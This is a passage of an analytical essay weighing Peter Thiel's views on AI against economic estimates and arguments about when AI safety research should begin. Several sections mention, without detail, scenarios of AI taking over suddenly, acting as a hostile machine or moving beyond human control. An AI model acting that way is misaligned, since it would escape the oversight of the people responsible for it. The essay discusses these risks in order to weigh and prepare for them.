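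The advantage was smaller than McGrew implied. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, re-examined the games with Stockfish 4, a stronger program released in August 2013. In the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he compared the teams with an equal number of performances by computers from the same years. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked performances by how often the moves matched Stockfish's choices, but slightly less than half when he ranked them by average error size. Business Insider cites Regan's work when reporting Tyler Cowen's view that computers alone were overtaking the teams.

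Later evidence comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move and may use computers. The world championship final that ran from 2020 to 2022 produced 119 draws in 136 games, according to the forum post *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Excluding his games, only four of 120 had a winner. If human judgement still made much difference, players with better judgement should have won more often. The evidence isn't conclusive, because perfect play may lead to a draw and no computer entered on its own for comparison.

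The winner, Jon Edwards, had two wins and 14 draws. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) still sees a role for human reasoning. With White, he looks for openings that fix the pawns in place and leave room for long manoeuvres, even when the computer rates the position exactly equal. But he warns players not to let personal taste lead them into inferior openings, and he has given up his own favourite defence with Black. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an article by a veteran player, calls correspondence chess a canary in the coal mine for other disciplines.

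The history of chess shows why humans and computers that complement each other at one time may not do so later. A human partner is worth the difference between what the team achieves and what the computer achieves alone. That difference shrinks whenever the computer learns to do something the human was contributing, even if the human gets no worse. PayPal needed its analysts because the software could not adapt to new tricks. If the software could learn those tricks from the payments themselves, PayPal would need the analysts less.

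The book treats such limits as lasting. Thiel wrote that computers might do some of the tasks of lawyers, doctors and teachers but could not combine them effectively, which was a description of computers in 2014. He also criticised computer scientists' priorities, complaining that they break human abilities into specialised tasks for machines to master one by one. But that process could gradually turn computers from a complement to workers into a substitute for them. McGrew did acknowledge that chess is an unusually well-defined problem, so computers may take much longer to master other kinds of work.

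### Possible minds and a sudden takeover

Masters's notes on the 2012 class are the best record of what Thiel thought about strong AI before the book. According to Fortune's *Peter Thiel's Contrarian Strategy* (2014), Masters began posting his reconstructions of the lectures without permission, and when Masters later asked for it, Thiel told him to continue.

Thiel argued that possible minds far outnumber human ones by contrasting evolution with engineering. Evolution works by small steps, each of which has to survive in nature, so it can produce a bird but not a supersonic bird with titanium wings. Engineers don't have that restriction, so they might build minds that could never evolve anywhere in the universe. He then described a scale of intelligence that runs from a mouse through a stupid person to Einstein. He saw no reason why the scale should end slightly above Einstein, where people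 imagine AI to be. People might find an AI far beyond that point harder to understand than a mouse would find relativity.

This argument supports his claim that computers differ from people, but it is hard to reconcile with his later conclusion that computers are "tools, not rivals". It is also irrelevant to when human-level AI will arrive, because the number of possible minds doesn't determine how hard it is to build one that can do human work, and engineers don't search at random. Scott Brown told the class that his company, Vicarious, was looking for the principles behind the human brain, much as the builders of the first aeroplanes studied lift instead of making feathers.

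Thiel's guests doubted that AI would take over suddenly. Brown expected gradual gains. He thought people confused intelligence with will, since an AI might make accurate predictions without wanting anything. Eric Jonas, who ran a data-analysis startup called Prior Knowledge, questioned whether AI would quickly improve itself, because he saw no reason to assume that an AI built by people could build great AI. He also thought the limits of computation might restrain a hostile machine, and was more worried for the next generation than for his own.

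Both men had companies to promote, and Jonas joked that he worried less about the dangers than about when his firm would start making money. Their doubts are about what would happen once AI became powerful, so someone could share all of those doubts and still expect human-level AI by 2030.

The notes don't support the idea that human-level AI is a century away. McGrew guessed that a machine able to think like a terrorist was probably 20 years away. Brown wanted people to spend the next 13 years working out what to run on the supercomputers he expected in 14 years. Jonas said that nobody knew whether or when strong AI would arrive, but that it was plainly possible, since human brains exist.

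### The missing rate of progress

Forecasting when computers will match people requires knowing how far behind they are and how fast they are catching up. Thiel gave vivid examples of the gap but didn't estimate how fast it was closing, although the same chapter lists signs of progress: computers had beaten the world chess champion in 1997 and the best *Jeopardy!* contestant in 2011, and were driving cars in California by 2014.

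Thiel could have made a rough estimate even from his cat example. Le and colleagues noted that the human visual cortex has about a million times as many neurons and synapses as their network. Growing a network a million-fold takes about 20 doublings, or 30 years at one doubling every 18 months, a common version of Moore's Law. A network the size of the visual cortex would therefore arrive in about 2041. This calculation is too crude to rely on, because a large network may not be a capable one, and a much smaller one matched human scores on ImageNet within four years. But anyone who predicts a date after 2100 needs a reason to expect much slower progress than that.

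Thiel had discussed two possible reasons in class. One was that software might have a hidden limit, becoming so complicated that nobody could debug it, as he thought had partly happened to Microsoft Windows. The other was AI's long record of disappointment. He compared waiting for AI to waiting for a suitcase at an airport, where each passing minute makes its arrival more likely until so much time has passed that the bag has probably gone missing. Brown replied that in 1900 the same reasoning would have ruled out aeroplanes. Repeated failure is a fair reason to distrust a promise of AI within five years, but it doesn't show whether the wait will be 30 years or 90. According to the class notes, Thiel also said that if Moore's Law sped up, something like AI might arrive in just a few years.

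At the New York conference in 2015, Thiel said that people's intuitions about AI were "very poorly formed", then gave his own sense that human-level AI was much further off than people realised. If intuitions are poor, a forecaster should spread the probability over a wide range of dates, including early ones.

Thiel's advice not to let indefinite fears stop definite plans is sensible if it means that founders shouldn't abandon useful software because of Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. But a fear can be indefinite because few people have studied the danger, and someone who prefers definite plans could pay researchers to study it, as Thiel was doing at MIRI. His description of strong AI as "a cosmic lottery ticket" also seems inconsistent with the book's chapter "You Are Not a Lottery Ticket", which argues for planning the future rather than leaving it to chance.

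### What can be said for Thiel's view in 2014

Much of what Thiel wrote about the computers of 2014 was accurate. Google Translate gave rough translations by finding statistical patterns in text, the best systems could each do only a narrow job, and even the researchers who matched human scores on ImageNet warned against overinterpreting those scores. His business advice was also good for its time. By his account, Palantir was on track for $1 billion of sales that year, and more than 97% of recruiters used LinkedIn.

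His critics did not clearly have a better forecast. DeLong disagreed with Thiel about what automation would do to wages, but he too thought that original thinking might remain human "unless the Singularity comes". The Law & Liberty reviewer went further, arguing that medicine, cars and other industries were turning into branches of information technology and starting to improve exponentially, and suggesting that Thiel might live to see the Singularity. That was a reason to expect faster progress, but the reviewer gave no figures either.

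In 2014, a reader had good reason to think that strong AI was not about to arrive, but the book gave no good reason to put it in the next century. Thiel gave up his main argument for that date in December 2025, when he judged that AI was probably more of a substitute than a complement.

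## Is AI a technology on the scale of the internet, or a larger one?

After Thiel stopped offering dates for AGI, he mainly disputed the size of AI's effects. In June 2025 he told Ross Douthat that AI was roughly as big as the internet of the late 1990s. According to extracts in *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025), a post on the New Savanna blog, he thought the internet had added maybe one percentage point to annual GDP growth for 10 to 15 years, and he used that as a placeholder for AI. Growth at that rate would leave the economy 10% to 16% larger than it would otherwise have been. People who expect AGI soon think this is far too low, but a well-known economic estimate from 2024 put AI's effect over ten years at about a fifteenth of Thiel's figure.

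### The stagnation thesis

Thiel's guess grew out of his stagnation thesis, that progress slowed around 1970 but didn't stop. He told Douthat that ships, trains, cars and planes kept getting faster for more than 200 years, up to Concorde and the Apollo moon landings, and that most technology then slowed down. He makes an exception for computers, and says the world of "bits" has kept moving while the world of "atoms", such as energy, transport and medicine, has moved much less.

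Ngo and Nixon, who compiled Thiel's statements on progress, quote the figures he relies on. Travel speeds fell when Concorde retired in 2003. Oil cost $2 a barrel in 1973 and more than $100 in 2012. He wrote in 2011 that, after inflation, median incomes had risen by only 10% since 1973 and mean incomes by 29% (about 0.7% a year). By contrast, he says, wages rose sixfold from 1932 to 1972.

Some of these figures are weaker evidence of a technological slowdown than they seem. Oil exporters cut supplies in 1973, so the price of oil reflects politics as well as technology. A sixfold rise in 40 years is 4.6% a year, and Thiel starts counting near the bottom of the Great Depression. The gap between median and mean incomes reflects growing inequality, which can have causes other than slow technology. His numbers for American men's life expectancy show only a mild slowdown, from a gain of 4.7 years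 between 1970 and 1990 to one of 3.8 years between 1990 and 2010.

Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better measure, and it supports him. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, found that American labour productivity grew by 1.56% a year from 1974 to 1995, compared with a long-run average of about 2.25% since 1889. Growth then sped up before slowing to 1.56% again between 2004 and 2012. Even *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025), an essay critical of his thesis, acknowledges that regulation, the risk of lawsuits and bureaucratic science have held back some kinds of innovation.

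Slow growth in the past doesn't by itself make AI a small technology, but Thiel's explanation for the slowdown could apply to AI too. If factories become 5% more productive each year, that adds three percentage points to growth when manufacturing is 60% of the economy, but only one when it is 20%. Most people now do jobs that machines have hardly changed, and Thiel's examples are nurses, waiters, yoga instructors and kindergarten teachers.

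AI avoids part of this problem. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Arnon (2025) estimated that AI could automate about three-quarters of the work in office and administrative jobs and 68% in business and finance. The estimates were much lower for food service (18%), healthcare support (15.5%) and construction (9%). AI could therefore raise productivity in a large part of the service economy, though less in the jobs Thiel listed.

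### Is intelligence what holds progress back?

Thiel gave Douthat two further reasons for a modest estimate. The first was that the world has had plenty of smart people for decades, and "things have been stuck for other reasons". He suggested that some problems, such as dementia, may have no solution, or that society may not tolerate the unorthodox people who would try crazy experiments. In either case, AI would run into the same obstacles as people. He also suspected that AI might be "just conventionally smart", and that a conformist machine would not make important discoveries.

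Nuclear power illustrates Thiel's point about obstacles. In his account, environmentalism and fears about the spread of nuclear weapons defeated the industry, and better reactor designs might not have saved it. Medicine fits his point less well. He has suggested that new drugs may be scarce because of regulators, timid scientists or the extreme complexity of human biology. If complexity is the problem, more intelligence could help a great deal.

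Whether AI is conformist depends on how its developers train it. Training on human writing pulls a language model towards what people usually say. But developers can also reward it for answers that a computer can check, such as a program that runs or a proof with no errors. This favours a correct answer nobody has thought of over a popular wrong one. Thiel has observed that chess computers play differently from people, and better. His worry about conformity is more serious in fields where nobody can check an answer quickly. A new theory of ageing might take decades to test, and until then developers could reward a model only for sounding plausible to experts.

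### How much did the internet add?

One benchmark for comparing AI with the internet is American labour productivity, which grew by 3.06% a year from 1995 to 2004, while firms were buying computers and going online. That was 1.5 percentage points faster than in the two decades before. Over nine years, the extra growth raised output per hour by about 14%.

Byrne and colleagues traced about half of the speed-up to information technology. The combined gains from making and using computers, software and communications equipment rose from 0.77 percentage points a year to 1.50. The extra 0.73 points would raise output per hour by nearly 7% over nine years. Most of the other half came from efficiency gains in the rest of the economy. Some of those gains may also have depended on the internet, for example if shops used it to reorganise their deliveries, but the calculation can't show how many.

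"The scale of the internet" therefore means somewhere between 0.7 and 1.5 points of extra growth a year for about a decade. Thiel's 1% falls inside that range, though it may slightly overstate the internet's effect, since information technology includes many chips and programs that had nothing to do with going online. The boost also ended, and from 2004 to 2012 information technology contributed only 0.64 points a year, less than before the boom.

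### Acemoglu's estimate and its successors

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated how much the AI of that time would raise total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a Marginal Revolution blog post about his paper of the same name, puts his estimate at 0.71% over ten years, or 0.07% a year. The blogger would have found 0.71 points a year plausible, which is about equal to the boost from information technology after 1995.

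Acemoglu's central formula is a single multiplication:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

He judged that AI could in principle take over tasks worth about 20% of GDP, but that firms would find only 23% of these worth automating, which leaves 4.6% of GDP. A total gain of 0.71% then implies an average saving of about 15% on those tasks. The saving is that small because AI cuts only the labour cost, by roughly a quarter.

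The result depends mostly on the share of tasks that AI affects. Even if AI did those tasks for free, the formula would give a gain of only 4.6% over the decade, less than half of what Thiel's placeholder implies. If AI instead affected half of the economy at the original 15% saving, the gain would be about 7.5%. But a better or cheaper AI would also change this share more than any other input. The 23% comes from research by Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision, a different kind of AI from the language models that office workers now use. Acemoglu also gave a lower estimate, under 0.55%, because the early studies had measured tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and he expected smaller savings on work that depends on context and has no clear measure of success.

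Arnon applied the same formula in September 2025 and got roughly twice the gain, 1.5% by 2035, mainly because he read a scale from Eloundou and colleagues differently. They had sorted tasks into five levels by how much of each task AI could do. The middle level covered tasks that AI could do 50% to 90% of, and for convenience they gave it a score of 0.5. Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do exactly half of such a task, and since he counted only tasks above one half, he left out the whole level. Arnon counted these tasks at 70%, which accounted for most of the increase in the exposed share of GDP from 20% to 40%. The estimate can't be very precise, since it depends so heavily on how this one score is interpreted.

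Arnon added a timetable based on how quickly earlier technologies spread. He put AI's contribution to TFP growth at 0.01 percentage points in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030. He expects it to peak at 0.2 in 2032, then fade as firms run out of new tasks to automate.

Both estimates assume that firms use AI to do existing work more cheaply. Arnon acknowledged leaving out new products and any effect on innovation. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on an effective altruism forum, objects that Acemoglu dismissed these effects in a sentence although they matter most. It suggests that productivity growth could double if researchers in more fields could use computing power to make discoveries. Doubling the slow rate of about 1.5% a year would match the whole speed-up of 1995 to 2004.

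### Productivity since 2025

American labour productivity rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is half a point faster than in the slow decades but well below the rate of the internet boom. In the third quarter itself, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, although the rate in manufacturing was only 0.3%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That quarter accounts for about 0.9 points of the year's 2.1%, which means productivity grew at an annual rate of only about 1.6% over the previous three quarters. The bureau gave no reasons for the jump, and productivity growth often swings from one quarter to the next.

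Several observers say AI has yet to pay off economically. The chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, wrote in October 2026 that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology industry, as Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) reported. A Stanford study published the next month found that AI "is not yet paying its way", according to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026). Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects the gains to appear only when companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building new things with it.

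These figures make it hard to argue that AI has already had an effect as large as the internet's, but they are little help in predicting whether it will. Arnon forecasts an effect of less than a tenth of a point in 2026, which is too small to detect in national statistics, so the same data would fit either his forecast or no effect. Older technologies also took time. Byrne and colleagues note that electricity sped up productivity growth for about a decade, but only after a long lag.

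### The case for slow effects

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), makes the fullest case that AI's effects will be gradual. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean small. They reject the idea of AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own. They offer their thesis as a description of today's AI, a forecast and advice on how to treat it. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) treats whether AI is normal as the question underlying the whole debate.

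Their forecast depends on distinguishing three stages that people often confuse. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion is the spread of the product, as people begin to use it and then change how they work to suit it. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan warned of a big gap between models and products, and said that we can't judge whether a product is useful from tests of a model. A model might pass a law exam and still be little help to a lawyer who spends the day talking to clients and finding out what happened.

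Reorganizing work around a new technology is usually the slowest part of adopting it. When factories first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. A hospital that buys AI to read scans may likewise gain little until it changes who sees each patient and who is responsible for mistakes.

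Narayanan and Kapoor expect that in fields where errors are dangerous, the use of AI will trail its capabilities by decades, because institutions and regulators limit how fast it can spread. Physical work also limits how much AI can speed things up. If a new drug needed two years of design and eight years of trials, and AI cut the design to a day, the drug would still take eight years because patients' bodies would respond no faster.

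Early surveys partly support this picture. Arnon cites one in which 26% of American workers used generative AI at work in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT was released. He describes this adoption as somewhat faster than that of earlier technologies, but similar to the spread of personal computers in the early 1980s. Such technologies typically reached 40% to 50% of workers within ten years and then spread more slowly. But in a survey that counts users, someone who has AI write one email a week counts the same as someone who has it do most of their job.

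In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They found it strange that many readers had come to their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them, since one product should not change anyone's mind about where AI is heading. They also suggested that seeing AI as normal technology and expecting superintelligence are opposed worldviews, each of which can seem obviously true to the people who hold it. If so, both sides need to name in advance the evidence that would change their minds.

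Their argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and building sites. It is weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research the day they finish it, without having to persuade outside customers or rebuild much.

### The case for accelerating growth

The opposing case starts with those companies. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The author admits to sharing the wish, but a wish is no evidence either way. A better argument comes from the economics of growth, in which research produces ideas and ideas raise output. One simple model is:

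growth rate of technology = c × R ÷ A^β

Here A is the level of technology, R is the number of researchers, c is a constant and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If R stays the same, technological growth slows as A rises. The number of human researchers can't grow much faster than the population forever, so technological growth eventually settles at a low rate. The model offers another explanation for the stagnation Thiel describes that doesn't depend on cultural decline or too much regulation.

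If AI does the research, better technology lets the same computers run more AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Growth is then proportional to A^(1−β). It speeds up with each advance if β is less than 1, but fades if β is more than 1, because ideas get harder to find faster than the number of researchers grows.

Suppose AI researchers take a year to double the level of technology, which also doubles their own number. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next one takes nine months and the one after that less than seven. If each needs three times as much work, the next one takes 18 months and the one after that 27. Progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last. Taken literally, the faster sequence reaches an infinite level of technology after four years, which is impossible. A shortage of chips, energy or laboratory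 time would stop it first, and the model doesn't predict how far technology would advance before then.

Growth in the physical economy could also reinforce itself. Today, a factory that doubles its machines without hiring anyone usually produces far less than twice as much, because it lacks people to run them. If machines could do every worker's job, including making more machines, doubling the number of machines could double output. The economy could then grow about as fast as machines could build copies of themselves, if it had enough energy and raw materials.

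Both forms of growth require AI to do almost everything. If AI does half the steps of a research project instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the project goes only twice as fast. If AI does 90%, it goes ten times as fast, and making AI better at its own steps adds nothing. The remaining human or physical steps limit the project's speed, as in the drug example. Naam (2026) takes the sceptic's side on self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. The introduction to his article describes belief in a rapid take-off as widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and people who work on AI safety.

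Believers in fast growth also have an answer to Thiel's remark about smart people. They argue that his evidence comes from a world in which the number of smart people changes slowly. A university that hires three brilliant biologists needs people with some 25 years of education, and the new hires still share the same technicians and fill in the same forms. A company with an AI that could do a biologist's desk work could start 100,000 copies in a day, if it had the computers and could run each copy for less than a biologist's salary. The copies could also do the dull work that delays research, such as checking data and preparing safety documents. They would make unorthodox ideas easier to try too, because a company could assign a thousand copies to a strange theory for a month, while a professor may have to risk a career on it.

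This is a good reply wherever skilled work is scarce. It applies less to nuclear power, which in Thiel's account was held back by opposition, and not at all to the length of a clinical trial. Thiel's suspicion about conformity also becomes more serious when the workers are copies, because a hundred thousand copies of one system may all overlook an idea that someone among a hundred thousand people with different teachers, grudges and hunches might notice.

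### What each side expects by 2031

The estimates imply very different gains over the next five years, although Acemoglu and Arnon measure TFP and Thiel's placeholder refers to GDP.

| View | Extra growth each year | Total gain after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's 2024 estimate | 0.07 points | About 0.4% |
| Arnon's 2025 estimate | 0.09 points in 2027, 0.18 in 2030 | Less than 1% |
| Thiel's placeholder | About 1 point | About 5% |
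| AI automates research soon | Small at first, then larger every year | No fixed figure |

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is compatible with every row except the last. They predict that in 2031 AI will be common in programming and office work, while hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous will still be far behind what the technology can do. People who expect AI to automate research before 2031 predict that growth will pass the 3% a year of the internet boom and keep rising. Those who expect this in the 2030s could accept Arnon's numbers until 2031 and keep their view. Over the next few years, the pace of AI research, which several groups now measure directly, should therefore be better evidence than GDP of which view is right.

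Thiel once argued that automation and productivity growth are the same question, so if automation is happening, it will show up in the productivity numbers. He thought runaway automation might bring GDP growth of 3% to 4% a year. Several years of growth at that rate, with AI as the likely cause, would count against his claim that things are still slow. But that growth would also fit his comparison of AI to the internet, which arrived during a boom of that size.

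### Why a small economic effect could still be dangerous

GDP measures what people produce and sell, so it is a poor guide to what a technology could destroy. Nuclear weapons account for a tiny part of any country's output, yet a few hundred of them could kill more people than any earlier war. Thiel makes a similar point when he compares AGI to an alien landing. In the 2016 version that Ngo and Nixon quote, he says the first question is whether the aliens are friendly, not how they would affect unemployment.

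Some of the obstacles that keep AI's economic effects small don't reduce its danger. A hospital needs approval, insurance and trained staff before it can rely on AI, but a criminal who wants malicious software needs none of these. Economic statistics would also be a late warning, because if AI spreads as earlier technologies did, half of all workers may not use it until the 2030s, while the company that builds a new system has it from the start.

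Narayanan's slides list the speed of AI's effects and the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as separate questions. Slow adoption can reduce some of those risks. If power companies and armies are slow to give AI control of their equipment, it will have fewer chances to cause accidents there, and people will have more time to learn from small failures. But slow adoption doesn't protect against people who deliberately misuse AI, or against a system that does harm inside the company that built it.

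## If advanced AI were a century away, could it be left for later?

Suppose Thiel was right in 2014 that no computer will replace people before the 22nd century. Whether strong AI could then wait, as he concluded, also depends on how long it would take to make such a machine safe. Work that takes ten years could start in 2090, but work that takes 120 years should have started in 1980.

### How bad and how soon

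Rob Bensinger argued in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that how severe a danger is and when it will arrive are separate questions. His example was that someone can expect quantum computers to upend computer security the moment they arrive without expecting them soon. He was answering two critics of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had told everybody to relax because human-level AI was so far off, and the philosopher John Searle thought Bostrom was warning of an imminent apocalypse. *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk* had already raised the same objection to Thiel's "tail risk" answer.

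The people raising the alarm did not expect AGI soon. In a 2013 survey of the most cited AI researchers, the median estimates were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Bostrom thought these dates were too early, as did Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director. In MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), Muehlhauser explained that he wanted work to begin because safety looked harder than managing climate change and would need several decades of preparation. Thousands of people were already working on climate change, whose worst effects were also decades away, but only a handful were working on AI safety.

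Bensinger thought that reliable AGI would probably be much harder to build than AGI of any kind. If AGI was 200 years away but safe AGI was 250 years away, the long wait would be little comfort. He quoted the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who observed that researchers are seldom interested in securing a new capability until somebody has shown that it is possible. Security also earns nothing, so companies tend to underinvest in it.

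The 250 years are hypothetical, and Bensinger did not show that safety work would take that long. His argument shows only that a late date for AGI isn't enough to determine when that work should start. The argument barely weakens Thiel's lecture answer, since a longer timeline is a good reason to worry less. But *Zero to One* treated a longer timeline as a reason to leave the matter to another century.

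### The asteroid and the overcrowded planet

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, made an early version of the argument from lead time in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014). They imagined a superior alien civilisation sending word that it would arrive in a few decades. Nobody would wait until the aliens arrived to start preparing. Thiel also compares AGI with aliens, but his comparison begins when they land, which leaves no time to prepare.

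The right time to worry, according to Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), depends on when a problem will arrive and on how long people need to prepare and carry out a solution:

latest safe starting date = arrival date − time needed

The less people know about how long preventing a disaster will take, the earlier they have to start. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, governments would begin work at once, because they could not say in advance how much time they needed. If engineers guessed that deflecting it would take between 10 and 40 years, a start in 2059 might be early enough, but only a start by 2029 would be safe.

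Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google and Baidu. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought both might become real problems in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how to work productively on either. He made the same comparison in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, pointing out that people had not even landed on Mars yet.

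Early work looks sensible in Russell's asteroid example because engineers know what they have to do, and the laws of motion won't change before 2069. It looks foolish in Ng's Mars example because nobody can plan housing for a colony that doesn't exist. Settlers would also see the colony filling up slowly and have years to respond. Ng's comparison therefore assumes that there will be plenty of warning and that early work is useless, while Russell's assumes that preparation may be slow and that early work will help. AI in 2015 didn't resemble either case very closely, since nobody knew when it would arrive or what the finished machine would be like.

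A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum discussion about "unfriendly" AI, complained that Ng had chosen a problem that would be absurd to work on until several other things had happened. Ng still had to show that AI safety is such a problem. Russell objected that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas the world is already spending huge sums to make AI more capable. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race there without considering what people would breathe.

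This is a good answer to the suggestion that AGI may never come, but a weaker one to Ng's doubt about early work, because engineers already know what human lungs need. Russell did have an idea for useful early work. He thought the basic fault was building machines to pursue a fixed objective, since people can't state everything they care about. If he is right, researchers can look for a better design without knowing what kind of computer will run it.

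Ng remains sceptical but has shortened his timescale. In February 2026 he said AGI was still decades away, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. If safety needs several decades of preparation, as Muehlhauser thought, Ng's new timescale leaves little or no time to spare.

### Two forecasts with the same middle date

Forecasters can't honestly give a single date for AGI, as they can for an asteroid's arrival. Suppose that in 2014 two forecasters, Anna and Ben, both gave 2100 as their median, meaning they thought AGI was as likely to come before that year as after it. Both would have called AGI distant.

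Anna thinks AGI depends on a breakthrough that could happen in any year, so she gives every year the same chance. For her median to be 2100, that chance must be about 0.8%, because the probability of 86 years without a breakthrough is then 0.992^86, or about one half. Her probability that AGI arrives before 2034 is 1 − 0.992^20, or about 15%.

Ben thinks AGI needs a long series of small advances at a pace he can roughly predict. His forecast is a bell curve centred on 2100, with a standard deviation of 25 years. Under this forecast, the chance of AGI by 2034 is only about 0.4%, because 2034 is 66 years, or 2.64 standard deviations, before the centre.

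| AGI arrives | Anna (same chance every year) | Ben (bell curve) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2034 | 15% | 0.4% |
| Before 2050 | 25% | 2% |
| Before 2100 | 50% | 50% |
| After 2150 | 33% | 2% |

Anna thinks AGI within 20 years is more than 30 times as likely as Ben does, although she also thinks it much more likely than he does that AGI will still not exist in their great-grandchildren's time. If safety research takes 20 years, she has a strong reason to want it started immediately, while Ben can reasonably say that there is time. Calling both forecasts "distant" hides their disagreement about the next 20 years, which matters most for deciding when to begin.

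Forecasts like Anna's were less eccentric than they may sound. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalled in 2025 that a 2016 essay took 8,500 words to argue that advanced AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Anna would have accepted that figure and still expected advanced AI not to arrive until 2100.

The economist Robin Hanson has argued for a forecast closer to Ben's. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he disagreed with giving AGI the same chance of arriving every year, because most innovation consists of many small improvements, like those that gradually raised the speed of the best locomotives. If researchers have taken 70 years to get halfway to AGI, they are unlikely to cover the other half in five. On this view, the wait might turn out 10% longer or shorter than expected, but not 90% shorter. Hanson agreed, though, that if every year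 did have the same chance and the average wait were two centuries, the half a percent chance of AGI next year would be high enough to justify doing something.

Steady progress lets us predict when advanced AI will arrive only if we know how much work remains. Hanson recognised this and proposed asking people with long experience of AI research, because they have seen how many different problems a general machine would have to solve. But Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950 and found no difference between those of experts and non-experts. Both groups tended to predict that it was 15 to 25 years away, whenever they made the prediction.

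Brooks cited that study as a reason to relax. Sotala replied that if everyone is guessing, nobody should be confident that AI is far off either. Bensinger compared AI to flight, as Scott Brown had in Thiel's class. He said the failures known in 1850 gave nobody grounds for saying that flight would take centuries, but that people in 2015 might equally have been in the position of someone in 1750. Both replies support a wide spread like Anna's, though not necessarily an equal chance every year.

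Thiel never gave a spread of arrival dates, and his remarks from around 2014 don't settle whether his view was closer to Ben's or Anna's. "A worry for the 22nd century" sounds like Ben, but "tail risk" sounds more like Anna, since only she gives an early arrival a serious probability.

The philosopher Toby Ord warns against using this kind of uncertainty to justify picking a convenient date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, written in March 2026, he describes a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't act as if it won't erupt just because experts find that outcome credible too. Ord also doesn't expect the uncertainty about AI to clear up in time, since the best evidence may come only when advanced AI arrives.

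### The best case for waiting

Hanson expects AI to be a large part of the world one day and to deserve a lot of effort then. But he thinks people will know more about the problem by that time, and money saved now will buy more work. He imagines asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, addiction to social media or police intrusions on privacy. They could not have founded a useful field of nuclear safety, because they had no idea what a nuclear weapon was. He thinks a new field makes sense only if the time needed to build it roughly matches the time left before people need it.

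He also fears that if people hear for decades that AI is dangerous and nothing happens, they may ignore a later warning when the danger is real.

People who took the danger seriously made some of the same points. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), called the main difficulty nearsightedness, because a researcher who spends ten years on AI safety may later find that she chose the wrong danger or the wrong approach, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He judged it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, describes a safety project, recommended for a $119,670 grant, whose summary included the expectation that superintelligent systems would have different architectures from those of the day. The safety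 researcher Rohin Shah summarised four conversations with optimists about AI, himself included, and reported that they expected the problem to become easier as evidence about powerful systems accumulated.

Early work also competes with work on present problems. Ng complained that talk of evil AI was helping to cover up the more serious issue of lost jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). Toner recalls that others wanted to concentrate on bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. This would be a strong objection to moving thousands of researchers into AI safety, but it was weaker in 2014, when so few people worked on safety that moving them all to these problems would hardly have helped.

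Hanson's argument also depends on his expectation that concrete signs of trouble will appear early enough to act on. Yudkowsky had argued for early work because AGI might appear suddenly in one place and quickly move beyond anyone's control. Hanson accepted that such a scenario would justify starting early, but thought Yudkowsky overestimated its probability. They disagree about when to start largely because they disagree about how suddenly AGI will arrive.

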